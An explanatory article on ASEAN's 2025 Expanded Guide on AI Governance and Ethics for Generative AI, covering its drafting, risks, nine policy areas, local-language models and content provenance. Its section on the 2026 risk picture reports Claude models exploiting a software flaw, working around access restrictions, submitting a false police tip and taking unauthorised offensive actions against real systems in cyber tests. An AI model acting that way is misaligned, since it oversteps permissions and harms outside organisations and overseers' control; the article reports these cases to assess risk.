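# The Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics for Generative AI (2025)

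## What the Guide is and how it was written

The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* (the Guide) is a 52-page document of policy advice on generative artificial intelligence (AI), which produces text, images, audio, video or computer code. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) released it in Bangkok on 17 January 2025 as a supplement to a 2024 guide on older kinds of AI. The Guide describes six present risks and several longer-term ones, and lists 14 things for ASEAN to explore in nine policy areas. It is voluntary and does not change any country's laws.

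ASEAN is a political and economic union founded in 1967. It had ten members when the Guide came out: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Timor-Leste became the eleventh on 26 October 2025, as ASEAN's *Forging a New Era* (2025) records. The ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN), which brings together each country's digital technology minister once a year, is responsible for digital policy. ASEAN's directory of its digital bodies, *Major Sectoral Bodies/Committees*, lists a meeting of senior officials (ADGSOM) below the ministers, and working groups on particular subjects below that.

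The ministers mainly decide on a programme of joint work and do not legislate. In Bangkok, they approved a work plan and budget for the year, chose its priorities and endorsed projects with outside partners such as China, Japan and the European Union (ASEAN, 2025). A year later, at their sixth meeting, they endorsed 17 projects for 2026 (ASEAN, 2026).

Policy documents contrast generative AI with "traditional" AI, which classifies things or predicts them. A bank might use traditional AI to score loan applications, or a shop to recommend purchases. Its typical techniques include logistic regression and decision trees, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), the Singaporean document on which the Guide draws (the Singapore framework). A generative system produces new content, usually in response to a short written instruction called a prompt.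 It is built on one or more foundation models, which are statistical models that engineers train on a large body of content and then adjust for quality or safety. The system also includes computing infrastructure, a user interface, further safety measures and the application itself. Different companies often supply these parts, so much of the Guide is about who is responsible for what. The Guide also asserts, without citing a source, that generative systems "are not creative, self-aware, or intelligent".

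### From the 2024 Guide to Bangkok

The plan for a separate text on generative AI comes from the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (the 2024 Guide). ASEAN's digital masterplan for 2021 to 2025 had called for regional guidance on good practice in AI, and the digital ministers endorsed the 2024 Guide at their fourth meeting, in Singapore, in February 2024. Although ChatGPT had been available for more than a year by then, the 2024 Guide deals mainly with traditional AI and covers generative AI only near the end, in its recommendations for the region. It lists six risks of generative AI and recommends that ASEAN set up a working group on AI governance with representatives of every member state. It also recommends developing guidelines for generative AI, which it says would be "a good initial project" for the group. Its suggestions for those guidelines include two that reappear in the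 Guide: a framework for sharing responsibility between the parties that build and use a system, and digital watermarks that would let people recognise AI-generated material.

In the joint statement of that February meeting, published by ASEAN (2024), the ministers welcomed the recommendation to set up a working group, "including initial work on generative AI". The Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI) was formed the following month at a retreat of senior officials and telecommunications regulators in Phnom Penh, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)* by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA, the government agency for digital industry and media, chairs the group and had also led the work on the 2024 Guide.

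Others in ASEAN besides the WG-AI were also working on generative AI. ASEAN's *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024) records that in June 2024 the region's science ministers took note of a separate discussion paper on the responsible development and use of generative AI, which identified gaps in policy, law and regulation and was to complement the 2024 Guide. The Guide's list of works consulted does not include that paper, though ASEAN describes the list as incomplete.

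The WG-AI had a draft by October 2024. Representatives of all ten member states discussed it at a workshop in Phnom Penh on 17 October, and each government was by then consulting its own stakeholders, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN nations collaborate on AI governance, Cambodia leads regional efforts*. Khov Makara, a secretary of state at Cambodia's telecommunications ministry, told the workshop that ASEAN meant to oversee the whole AI ecosystem, from computing capacity to the relations between companies, without imposing rigid regulation. It is hard to establish who the national stakeholders were or what they changed in the draft, because the Guide's methodology appendix mentions "extensive consultations" between member states without further detail.

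The fifth ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) took place in Bangkok on 16 and 17 January 2025. In their joint statement (ASEAN, 2025), the ministers "welcomed" the Guide but did not say they had endorsed, adopted or launched it. *Three Guides Unveiled at ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) 2025* (PDPC, 2025), from Singapore's data protection regulator, describes the Guide as "unveiled", together with a guide on anonymising data and another on contract clauses for data transfers. In August, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), said in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* that the ministers had "approved" the Guide in January.

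The ministers probably had no reservations about the expanded Guide, even though they only "welcomed" it after having "endorsed" the 2024 Guide a year earlier. In the same statement they also "welcomed" recommendations against online scams, and Singapore's digital ministry says the member states endorsed those recommendations (MDDI, *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting*, 2025).

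The ministers did adopt one text that draws on the Guide, ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), dated 17 January. In it, they agreed to pursue trusted development and deployment of generative AI through the WG-AI, along the lines of the Guide, and widened the group's responsibilities to include AI policy, safety, laws, regulations and standards. This settled who would lead on AI, which concerns many ASEAN bodies, including those that deal with trade, science and health. In *Opening Remarks at the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting*, Singapore's minister, Teo (2025), credited the secretary-general with suggesting that the digital ministers and their officials lead on AI and advise the other bodies. The WG-AI, which had written the Guide, thus became the coordinator of ASEAN's AI work in general.

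### Who shaped the text

In the Guide's conclusion, ASEAN states that all member states developed it collaboratively. MDDI adds that the Guide "took reference from" the Singapore framework, which the WG-AI adapted for ASEAN's context. The two accounts are compatible, but the second explains more of the Guide's content. Singapore had published its framework on 30 May 2024 (the date of MLex's *Singapore releases model-governance framework for generative AI*, 2024), less than five months before the Phnom Penh workshop on the draft.

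Both documents divide the subject into nine "dimensions", and the names and the order are the same:

1. Accountability: how the companies that build, host and deploy a system divide responsibility
2. Data: the quality of training material and the terms for using it
3. Trusted Development and Deployment: safety practices, and openness about them
4. Incident Reporting: what organisations do when a system fails or causes harm
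5. Testing and Assurance: checks by outside parties
6. Security: defence against attacks on AI systems
7. Content Provenance: ways to tell where a piece of media came from
8. Safety and Alignment Research & Development (the Singapore framework shortens the last three words to "R&D" in its table of contents): study of how to make models safer
9. AI for Public Good: wider access, public services and training

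Ten governments drafting from scratch would be unlikely to arrive at that list. The Guide's methodology appendix names some thirty works, including the Singapore framework, the EU's AI Act, a Chinese safety framework and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST. Judging by the outline, the Singapore framework was the template. Singapore could also influence the Guide because it chaired the WG-AI through IMDA and chaired the digital ministers' meeting during the year of drafting. But the other nine governments commented on a draft, and the advice under the shared headings differs in places from Singapore's, mainly because it concerns what a regional body can do.

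According to the methodology appendix, ASEAN also consulted experts from Accenture, a global consulting and technology services firm with about 750,000 employees, on the development and deployment of generative AI. The appendix names no other firm in that role. The introduction's forecast of a nearly S$6 trillion economic opportunity through 2038 comes from an Accenture study. The figure covers the wider Asia-Pacific region, so it is a poor guide to Southeast Asia's share. One of the four use cases that illustrate the recommendations is Accenture's Responsible AI Internal Programme, which the firm uses to screen its AI projects for risk and train its staff.

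According to the Guide, member states submitted all four use cases: Accenture's programme; PhoGPT, a Vietnamese language model from the company VinAI; ThaiLLM, a publicly funded Thai language model; and Project Moonshot, a language-model testing toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up in 2023. PDPC lists all four. MDDI gives three as examples, leaving out Accenture's.

### How the two guides divide the work

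The 2024 Guide is mainly for organisations. It distinguishes between a developer, which designs, codes or produces an AI system, and a deployer, which puts one to use. It gives both practical instruction on how to set up internal oversight, decide how much human involvement a decision needs given its risk, manage data and models over a system's life, and communicate with the people the system affects. An annex provides a questionnaire for assessing risk. The recommendations for governments come after the advice to organisations and are much shorter.

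ASEAN designed the Guide as a resource for policymakers, but its chapter of recommendations is only for those at the ASEAN level. According to a note at the start of that chapter, advice to national governments was outside the project's scope. An official drafting a national rule on deepfakes would therefore find a description of the problem and some examples of what others have tried, but no model rule. A company that wants to know how to organise an oversight committee must go back to the 2024 Guide, whose definitions, recommendations and practices still apply unless the expanded Guide specifies otherwise. This avoids repetition, but it means companies that use generative AI get much of their detailed guidance from a text about older technology.

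The main bridge between the two is a chapter on principles, in which the Guide does advise developers and deployers directly. It carries over the seven principles of the 2024 Guide:

- openness about the use of AI, and decisions that people can explain
- fair and equitable treatment
- safe and secure systems
- a focus on human needs ("human-centricity")
- protection of privacy and sound management of data
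- accountability and integrity among the people who design and deploy a system
- robust and reliable performance

Under each heading, the Guide restates the principle and explains what is different about generative AI. For fairness and privacy, it mostly adds familiar kinds of risk, such as biased or personal material in training data that developers gather from the internet. For explainability and accountability, generative AI calls the older advice itself into question.

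The 2024 Guide defines explainability as the ability to communicate the reasoning behind a system's decision in a way that people can understand. In its example, the deployer of a system that predicts cardiac arrest can tell doctors which factors, such as age or blood pressure, weighed most in the prediction, so that the doctors can judge for themselves. For "black box" models, whose decisions cannot be explained this way, the Guide says a deployer can instead document repeatability (the system gives the same result in the same situation) or traceability (an audit trail of how people built the system and how it reached its decisions).

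Generative models make all of this harder. They may produce several pages of prose where older systems gave a single score, people use them in many more settings, and their neural networks are difficult to interpret. The Guide concedes that organisations should ideally choose more explainable models but may not always be able to, and that traceability may also have limits. It mentions repeatability as a possible substitute, but acknowledges under robustness that generative systems are not deterministic, so their results can be expected only to fall within a certain range. Researchers are developing methods that analyse a model after it has produced an output, but it is still difficult to give ordinary users useful explanations. The main remaining option for now is transparency, which means that developers and deployers should make sure people know they are dealing with generative AI and how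 it uses data, though they may weigh this disclosure against protecting trade secrets.

Accountability is different for generative AI because more parties share control of the system. Under the 2024 Guide, the deployer is accountable for an AI system's decisions and legal compliance, which is reasonable when one organisation chooses the data, the model and the use. But a company's customer-service chatbot may now involve a developer that trained the language model, a cloud provider that hosts it, a software firm that sells the finished product and users whose prompts influence each answer. The company may be unable to see the training data or alter the model. The expanded Guide therefore treats responsibility as shared among these parties, in a way that reflects how control shifts between them, but it does not specify which party should answer for which failure. It still requires human accountability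 and proper oversight by management. For systems that turn out differently from what their makers intended, it also recommends continued testing for unforeseen behaviour, and terms and conditions that the parties can adapt as the system changes.

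## The risks the Guide names

The Guide's six risks have the same names as in the 2024 Guide. ASEAN calls a risk "new" if people do not usually associate it with traditional AI, and "enhanced" if traditional AI already carried it but generative AI changes its effects or the ways of reducing it. The chapter on risks does not classify the six as new or enhanced. Bias is clearly enhanced, since the 2024 Guide already mentions older algorithms that discriminated against female job applicants and failed to recognise the faces of dark-skinned women.

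The table condenses the expanded Guide's definitions, which are only a sentence or two each. The examples come from the fuller descriptions in the 2024 Guide.

| Risk | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes and anthropomorphism | A system makes coherent, persuasive errors, often called hallucinations | A language model gives a convincing but wrong answer to a medical question |
| Factually inaccurate responses and disinformation | A system amplifies false or misleading information, which shapes public opinion and erodes trust in reliable sources | Someone uses AI-generated text, images and video to make fake news that readers struggle to recognise |
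| Deepfakes, impersonation, fraudulent and malicious activities | A system creates realistic content that helps people deceive others or steal an identity | A fraudster sends an email without the spelling errors that used to give such messages away |
| Infringement of intellectual property rights | A developer trains a system on copyrighted works without a legal basis, or the output too closely resembles an existing work | A system that learned from copyrighted music without permission produces a close imitation |
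| Privacy and confidentiality | A system reveals data from its training material, or an employee discloses confidential data while using it | An attacker questions a model until it reveals records from a medical dataset |
| Propagation of embedded biases | A system reflects biases in its training data and reinforces stereotypes | An image generator responds to "African worker" with people in tattered clothing, and to "European worker" with wealthy people |

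### False and deceptive content

The two guides use "anthropomorphism" to refer to errors made by generative models. The word normally means attributing human qualities to something that is not human, as when a lonely user comes to regard a chatbot as a friend. ASEAN wrote in 2024 that the models' errors often appear coherent and human-like, which makes them easy to believe. Its other example is code with security weaknesses. Such code may run well and give the programmer no reason to check it.

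The Guide has little on users who treat chatbots as people, apart from its advice on disclosing the use of AI. Its chapter on risks does not cover emotional dependence or the risk that users will follow a chatbot's advice because it seems to care about them.

The descriptions suggest that "factually inaccurate responses" differ from mistakes in intent. When a model hallucinates, it produces plausible text that happens to be false, and nobody means to deceive. Disinformation starts with a person who wants others to believe something false and uses a model to write it, illustrate it and produce it in quantity. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Making a model more accurate will reduce hallucinations but may do nothing to stop a propagandist, who might even find the better model more useful. The 2024 Guide refers to malicious actors who intend to mislead. The expanded Guide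 shortens this to systems that "can amplify false or misleading information", which would also cover an honest error that thousands of people repeat.

Disinformation misleads people about events, while impersonation misleads them about who is speaking or writing. One tool for impersonation is the deepfake, a manipulated video or image that convincingly shows someone saying or doing something they never did. Another is the phishing email, which imitates a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. A deepfake can also spread disinformation. For example, a fake video of a finance minister announcing a devaluation would both impersonate the minister and misinform the public. ASEAN does not strictly separate the two, since its description of the deepfake risk mentions both impersonation and misinformation.

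### Copying, leaks and bias

The fourth heading in the table refers to intellectual property in general, but the descriptions in both guides cover copyright and not patents or trade marks. Copying can happen when a developer trains a model or when the model produces something. Training raises the legal question of whether the developer had permission to use the works or could rely on an exception in local copyright law, even if the model never reproduces any of them. For output, the question is whether a particular picture or song is too close to an existing one, and the company that publishes it may face legal problems as well as the developer.

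The 2024 Guide describes infringing output as content that resembles the "style and/or form" of a work without transforming it enough. This description is too broad, because copyright generally protects particular works and not styles. The expanded Guide drops the reference to style. It does not explain when training without permission is lawful, and its recommendations add little on that question.

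The privacy and confidentiality risk covers two kinds of leak. In the first, a model memorises examples from its training data closely enough to reproduce them. A user may then come across a stranger's personal details by accident, or an attacker may extract them on purpose. The stranger may never have used the system, because developers gather much of their training data from the internet. The second occurs when, for example, an employee pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot. The text leaves the company immediately, whether or not the model ever repeats it.

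Different people can prevent these two leaks. ASEAN advises organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, to anonymise it where this does not unjustifiably harm the model, and to build in safeguards that make the model refuse to disclose it. These measures do little to protect the contract, so the employer has to act, for example by setting rules on which tools staff may use. The Guide mentions "shadow IT", software that employees use without their organisation's approval, but only in passing, under security. The two problems can also combine if a provider trains its models on users' conversations, because a later model may then memorise the contract.

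The "African worker" example comes from a 2023 discussion paper by IMDA and the technology company Aicadium. The 2024 Guide uses it to show how bias spreads. Many companies build on the same foundation model, so a stereotype in that model can reappear in all their products. The expanded Guide describes further sources of bias. Internet data may overrepresent well-connected populations and widely spoken languages, the people who give feedback on a model's answers during fine-tuning may be biased, and users can introduce bias through their prompts.

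ASEAN cites two sets of test prompts for measuring bias. BOLD contains 23,679 prompts about profession, gender, race, religious belief and political ideology, and testers measure how positive or negative each response is. RealToxicityPrompts contains more than 100,000 prompts, which testers use with software that detects toxic text. Both sets are in English, which is a serious gap for ASEAN. A good score is weak evidence of how a model treats ethnic or religious groups when someone writes to it in Khmer or Tagalog.

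### A cloned voice

Suppose a fraudster finds a recording of a bank employee online, clones the voice with a generative system and calls one of the bank's customers. The caller warns that criminals have broken into the customer's account and asks the customer to transfer the money to a "safe" one. The customer recognises the voice and does so.

This is mainly a case of impersonation and fraud, and the 2024 Guide mentions voices among the content that makes impersonation possible. It may also fall under privacy, because a recording of an identifiable person's voice can be personal data and the employee never agreed to this use. It is not a hallucination, because the system did what the fraudster wanted. It is also not disinformation as the 2024 Guide uses the term, because the caller deceived one person and did not try to influence public opinion. It would be disinformation if the fraudster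 cloned a central bank governor's voice and posted a recording about the collapse of a bank. Copyright hardly applies, because it may protect a recording but generally does not protect the sound of someone's voice, and bias is not involved.

The categories work reasonably well here as a checklist of harms, but they do not help decide who should bear the loss, which could be the customer, the bank, the telephone company or the provider of the cloning tool.

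### Frontier and systemic risks

ASEAN describes the six risks as current, with "well-documented occurrence and mitigations". It separates them from frontier risks, which concern how people might use highly advanced systems, whether people can control those systems and whether the systems' goals match human values. A third group, systemic risks, comes from widespread adoption of the technology.

ASEAN's main concern about use is that a system could give someone dangerous knowledge they lack, such as knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons, or of effective cyber-attacks. It also includes scams, fraud and non-consensual deepfake pornography in this category. This is hard to justify, because ASEAN already lists scams and deepfakes as present risks, and people were making such pornography years before the Guide came out. The fraudulent phone call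 to the bank customer would count as both a present risk and a frontier risk.

Loss of control and misalignment are separate problems, although they are most dangerous together. People lose control of a system when they can no longer stop or correct it. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals in a way that harms human interests, even if engineers can still shut it down. The Guide's misalignment scenario combines the two. In it, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) improve themselves and work without human oversight. ASEAN reports that experts disagree about whether and when AI could become independent of human constraint, but that there is "broad consensus" that current technology can't do this. It names no source for this consensus.

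The systemic risks include effects on jobs, privacy and the environment. The Guide singles out the growing use of computing power, which raises energy demand and could increase carbon dioxide emissions and water consumption. It gives no figures for the region, so a government could not use this passage to estimate the effects on jobs or electricity demand. ASEAN acknowledges that there is not yet enough research to assess the risks rigorously and recommends further study.

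In discussing frontier and systemic risks, the executive summary uses the phrase "not widespread in ASEAN at this time", which could refer to the risks or to the highly advanced models behind them. Juwita (2025), in the Jakarta Post report *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*, took it to mean the technology, though the grammar slightly favours the risks. Neither reading is very reassuring about weapons or cyber-attacks, since someone outside the region can use an advanced model against a target inside it.

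### The risk picture in 2026

The Guide's remarks on control date from January 2025. Much of the later evidence comes from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, and concerns its own products. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

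In one case, a model told to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model sent the tip on 18 July, but the police learned of it only in October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip reached only the website's spam. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task.

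More serious incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. When Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, its model Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In all these tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released products.

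These incidents show that models already override restrictions at times, while the Guide places misaligned agents in "the longer term". None of them amounts to the escape from human control that the Guide discusses. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the models kept working on their exercises, did not try to hide their actions and in some cases tried to stop. The incidents also fit poorly into the Guide's six present risks, which mostly concern content, because the harm here came from actions. For instance, the tip to the police was false, but no person meant to deceive anyone, and a more accurate text would not have solved the problem because the model should not have submitted the form at all.

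Outside reviewers think a catastrophe from these models is unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's assessment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR's best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. This protection will weaken as models become more capable. The review also relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it redacted nothing.

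The "self-improving" systems in the Guide's misalignment scenario also look less remote now. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

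Misuse has moved furthest from a future risk to a present one. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers misused its models, and warned that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company has also seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. These accounts do not show how common such misuse is in Southeast Asia, but they make it hard to treat cyber-attacks and weapons knowledge as matters for future consideration, as the Guide does in its chapter heading.

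## What the Guide recommends in nine policy areas

In response to these risks, the Guide sets out 14 "areas for ASEAN to explore" under the same nine headings as the Singapore framework. Most of the wording is tentative. For example, ASEAN "can" convene a forum or "should consider" agreeing on a list. The table gives all 14 areas, with an example of what each could involve.

| Policy area | Area for ASEAN to explore | What it could involve |
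|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 1. A common understanding of shared responsibility | Forums that produce a voluntary framework or principles |
| Data | 2. Data sharing for models relevant to ASEAN | A catalogue of machine-readable data in regional languages |
| | 3. A common approach to personal data and data governance | Benchmarks for data quality, guidance on cross-border data flows |
| Trusted development and deployment | 4. Guidelines for developing and deploying generative AI | Baseline safety practices that each sector can adapt |
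| | 5. Common disclosure elements | Guidelines on what developers tell deployers |
| Incident reporting | 6. A common understanding of incident reporting and management | Shared definitions |
| Testing and assurance | 7. Regional benchmarks and testing tools | Tests in local languages, a list of preferred tools |
| Security | 8. Vulnerability detection | Advice on bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws |
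| | 9. Sharing of security knowledge | Case studies of attacks |
| | 10. Guidelines on security by design | A library of common threats |
| Content provenance | 11. Development of provenance technology and skills | A repository of real examples |
| Safety and alignment research | 12. Sharing of research | Dialogue between national AI safety institutes |
| AI for public good | 13. A compendium of use cases | Examples from public services, in several languages |
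| | 14. Awareness and education | Publicity campaigns and workshops |

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025) describes the Guide's recommendations as "generally similar" to those of the Singapore framework. The subjects and much of the reasoning are similar, but the two texts propose different measures. The Singapore framework, published by AI Verify Foundation, discusses insurance, accreditation for testers and extra oversight of high-risk models, while the Guide, written for a body that does not legislate, mostly proposes forums, shared terms and future guidelines. This difference is limited because the Singapore framework mostly suggests that policymakers consider its measures and does not put them into force.

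### Responsibility and incidents

The model for shared responsibility comes from cloud computing, in which a company rents computing power and storage from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The provider typically protects the data centres and machines, while the customer protects its own applications, data and staff accounts. A failed disk would then be the provider's responsibility, and an employee's weak password the customer's. ASEAN favours this approach because it separates the two roles and sets measurable service standards. It wants developers, cloud providers, deployers, regulators and civil society to develop a version for generative AI that also considers the role of users.

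AI Verify Foundation recommends dividing the duties according to how much control each party has, a rule the Guide's recommendation does not include. That control depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A deployer can change little about a closed model that it reaches through the developer's servers, but it can download and alter an open-weights model, whose trained parameters are public. It should download the model from a reputable platform to reduce the risk that someone has tampered with it.

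The comparison with cloud computing works best when people can tell which layer failed, and with generative AI they often cannot. If a hospital's chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the cause could be the model, an outdated document that the hospital supplied, the software firm's instructions or an ambiguous question from the patient. The harm may also fall on someone outside the arrangement, such as the bank customer who trusted a cloned voice but never used the cloning tool and has no contract with its provider.

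The Singapore framework also discusses what should happen after harm occurs. Some developers already promise to cover copyright claims against their customers. Governments could update their laws to make it easier for people to prove damage, and no-fault insurance could pay victims regardless of who was to blame, as some American motor insurance does. Such insurance might help the bank customer, but the AI Verify Foundation raises it only as an idea for further study and does not say who would pay for it. The Guide's recommendations do not cover compensation.

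On incident reporting, the AI Verify Foundation considers it essential to define "severe AI incidents" or set a threshold for formal reports. It cites the EU's AI Act, under which providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The Guide also states that reporting should depend on severity, but it recommends only a common understanding of what an incident is and how organisations should track and report it. It suggests using the OECD's definitions. This is a reasonable place to start, since countries cannot compare reports if they count different things, but a shared definition does not oblige anyone to report.

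### Labels for models

A food label tells buyers what they are eating without requiring them to visit the factory. Both documents apply the idea to AI, because a company that builds on another firm's model depends on what the developer discloses. AI Verify Foundation lists seven items that a label might include:

- the types of training data and how the developer processed them
- the training infrastructure and, where possible, its environmental impact
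- the main results of evaluations
- safety measures
- known risks and limitations
- the intended use
- how the developer will use and protect users' data

The Guide keeps the comparison with food but drops the list. It recommends that ASEAN look at guidelines on common disclosure elements, while protecting trade secrets and intellectual property. Its chapter on principles advises organisations to be open about the types of training data they use and how they processed it, which matches the first item on the list. It is unclear why the other items are missing, since the list was available and not very controversial. ASEAN may have wanted to wait for an international standard, since the Guide repeatedly urges it to align with global bodies.

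Good labels for generative AI will depend on common tests, just as food labels are useful because manufacturers measure the same nutrients in the same units. Developers do not yet share such tests. As the Singapore framework acknowledges, many evaluations are specific to one model and hard to compare, so a developer could fill in the "results" line using a test that no competitor uses.

AI Verify Foundation also proposes that developers give governments more information about models that pose potentially high risks, such as risks to national security. Policymakers would set a risk threshold above which additional oversight applies. The Guide notes that riskier applications usually have more safeguards, but it does not propose a threshold.

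Accenture's programme is an example of what a deployer can do for itself. The firm, which also advised on the Guide, started the programme in 2022 and focuses it on its riskiest projects. ASEAN reports that the whole workforce has received basic training and that deeper ethics training is available to the 30,000 people most directly involved. The Guide does not report how many projects Accenture changed or stopped because of the programme.

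### Data and tests in local languages

The Guide's largest addition to the Singapore framework concerns regional languages. AI Verify Foundation had already suggested that governments build datasets with local communities, including in languages with little digital text. ASEAN proposes doing this regionally, with countries sharing open datasets and helping smaller firms find training material. Such material is scarce in Thai, which an official at Thailand's Big Data Institute put at less than 0.4% of the data on the internet, compared with 40% for English, according to PostToday's *ThaiLLM กับก้าวสำคัญสู่สิทธิและคลังความรู้ AI ของประเทศไทย* (2026).

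The Guide presents three models as early steps. VinAI released one of them, PhoGPT, in 2023. It has 3.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The Guide says PhoGPT was trained on 102 billion words, but VinAI's download page, *PhoGPT 4B Chat*, lists 102 billion tokens, which are the pieces of text a model processes and are often shorter than words.

VinAI planned to extend PhoGPT to other ASEAN languages, but its generative AI division now belongs to the American chipmaker Qualcomm. VOV's *Qualcomm acquires Vingroup’s subsidiary Movian AI* reports that VinAI's parent group, Vingroup, split VinAI in November 2024, before the Guide came out, and created a new firm called MovianAI. In April 2025, Qualcomm (2025) announced that it had acquired MovianAI and that Hung Bui, VinAI's founder and one of PhoGPT's authors, would join Qualcomm. Anyone can still download PhoGPT, but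 few people do. The page for its chat version showed 925 downloads in a month in mid-2026.

ThaiLLM has made more progress. The Guide describes it as a project with about US$3 million in public money. Thailand's science agency, NSTDA, and its partners launched it in April 2026 in versions with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. *ThaiLLM launched to strengthen Thailand's national AI capacity* (The Nation, 2026) reports that research bodies and companies had already built four models on it. By September, Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok was testing it for screening patients, with doctors checking the results. NSTDA says ThaiLLM matches leading international models in understanding Thai context, but publishes no scores with this claim. One of the four models has "qwen3" in its name, the name of a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. This suggests the project may still rely partly on foreign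 technology.

SEA-LION, from the national research programme AI Singapore, is the most regional of the three. It supports 11 languages, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. The Guide describes it in a box rather than as one of the four use cases. It had more than 200,000 downloads by June 2026, according to The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026).

National models can also work against a common ASEAN data repository. Thai officials promote ThaiLLM partly because it keeps sensitive data in the country. Governments can easily share laws and other public documents, but hospital records are harder to share. The Guide says that guidance on data flows should respect each country's data sovereignty rules, but it doesn't explain how to reconcile those rules with more sharing.

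ASEAN also proposes open benchmarks that reflect the region's languages, cultures and values. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Translating the English bias tests that the Guide cites would not be enough, because insults and stereotypes differ between countries. Values will be the hardest to reflect, because the member states would have to agree on what counts as an acceptable answer about religion or politics, for example.

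ASEAN also suggests agreeing on a list of preferred testing tools. This would assure companies that testing is worth the expense and make testing firms easier to compare. Project Moonshot, which IMDA and its partners built in June 2024, is an obvious candidate. It runs benchmarks, automates red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into unsafe behaviour, and produces a report for non-technical managers. Some of its benchmarks are not public, which helps because a developer can raise a model's score by training it on public questions without otherwise improving it much. The Guide says Moonshot takes ASEAN's cultural context into account, though its developers are still working on adding languages.

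The Guide acknowledges that the region needs enough independent testers, but does not propose accrediting them. AI Verify Foundation suggests that an accreditation scheme could eventually check whether outside testers are competent and independent. Without accreditation, a customer could see which tool produced a result but might not know whether the tester had a stake in the result.

### Tracing where media comes from

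Of the six risks, only deepfakes have a policy area mostly devoted to them. The Guide discusses two technical ways to identify AI-generated media: watermarks, which are part of the content, and signed records that accompany it.

A digital watermark is a pattern that people normally cannot see or hear. In an image, one algorithm hides the pattern in the pixels and another scans for it later, as with Google DeepMind's SynthID. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can remain when someone copies the picture without the accompanying data. However, AI Verify Foundation noted in 2024 that only the company that inserted a watermark could read it, because there was no common standard. A newspaper checking a suspicious picture would have to try one company's detector after another.

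The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology companies, media and civil society groups, develops a standard for signed records. C2PA (2025) calls such a record a Content Credential or manifest. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. A camera or program records statements about a file, for example that someone created or edited it.
2. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and includes it in the record. Any change to those contents produces a different hash.
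3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate from an approved authority links the key to the signer.
4. The viewer's software computes the hash again, checks the signature and looks for the authority on C2PA's trust list.

If someone has altered the file since it was signed, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. Someone who edits the file with compatible software can add a new record that refers to the earlier version, so that viewers can follow the file's history. The record can also include the prompt someone gave a generative system.

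A valid record shows that nobody has tampered with the file or the record and that the signer is on a trusted list, but it does not prove that the picture is truthful. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, explains that trust depends on the signer's identity. If someone points a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake, the misleading picture may carry a genuine signature.

ASEAN warns that people can alter some watermarks and remove identifying metadata from files. The Singapore framework says some online platforms remove this metadata when users upload a picture, and that malicious actors might use these tools to make false content look authentic. People can avoid marking even more easily by using a generator that adds no mark. Since C2PA's system is voluntary, viewers can infer little about whether a picture is real from the lack of a record.

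Later research supports this caution. Young, Vaughan and colleagues assessed signed records, watermarks and fingerprinting (comparing a file with stored codes for known media) in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report from early 2026. They concluded that no single technology can reliably tell AI-generated from authentic media, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026).

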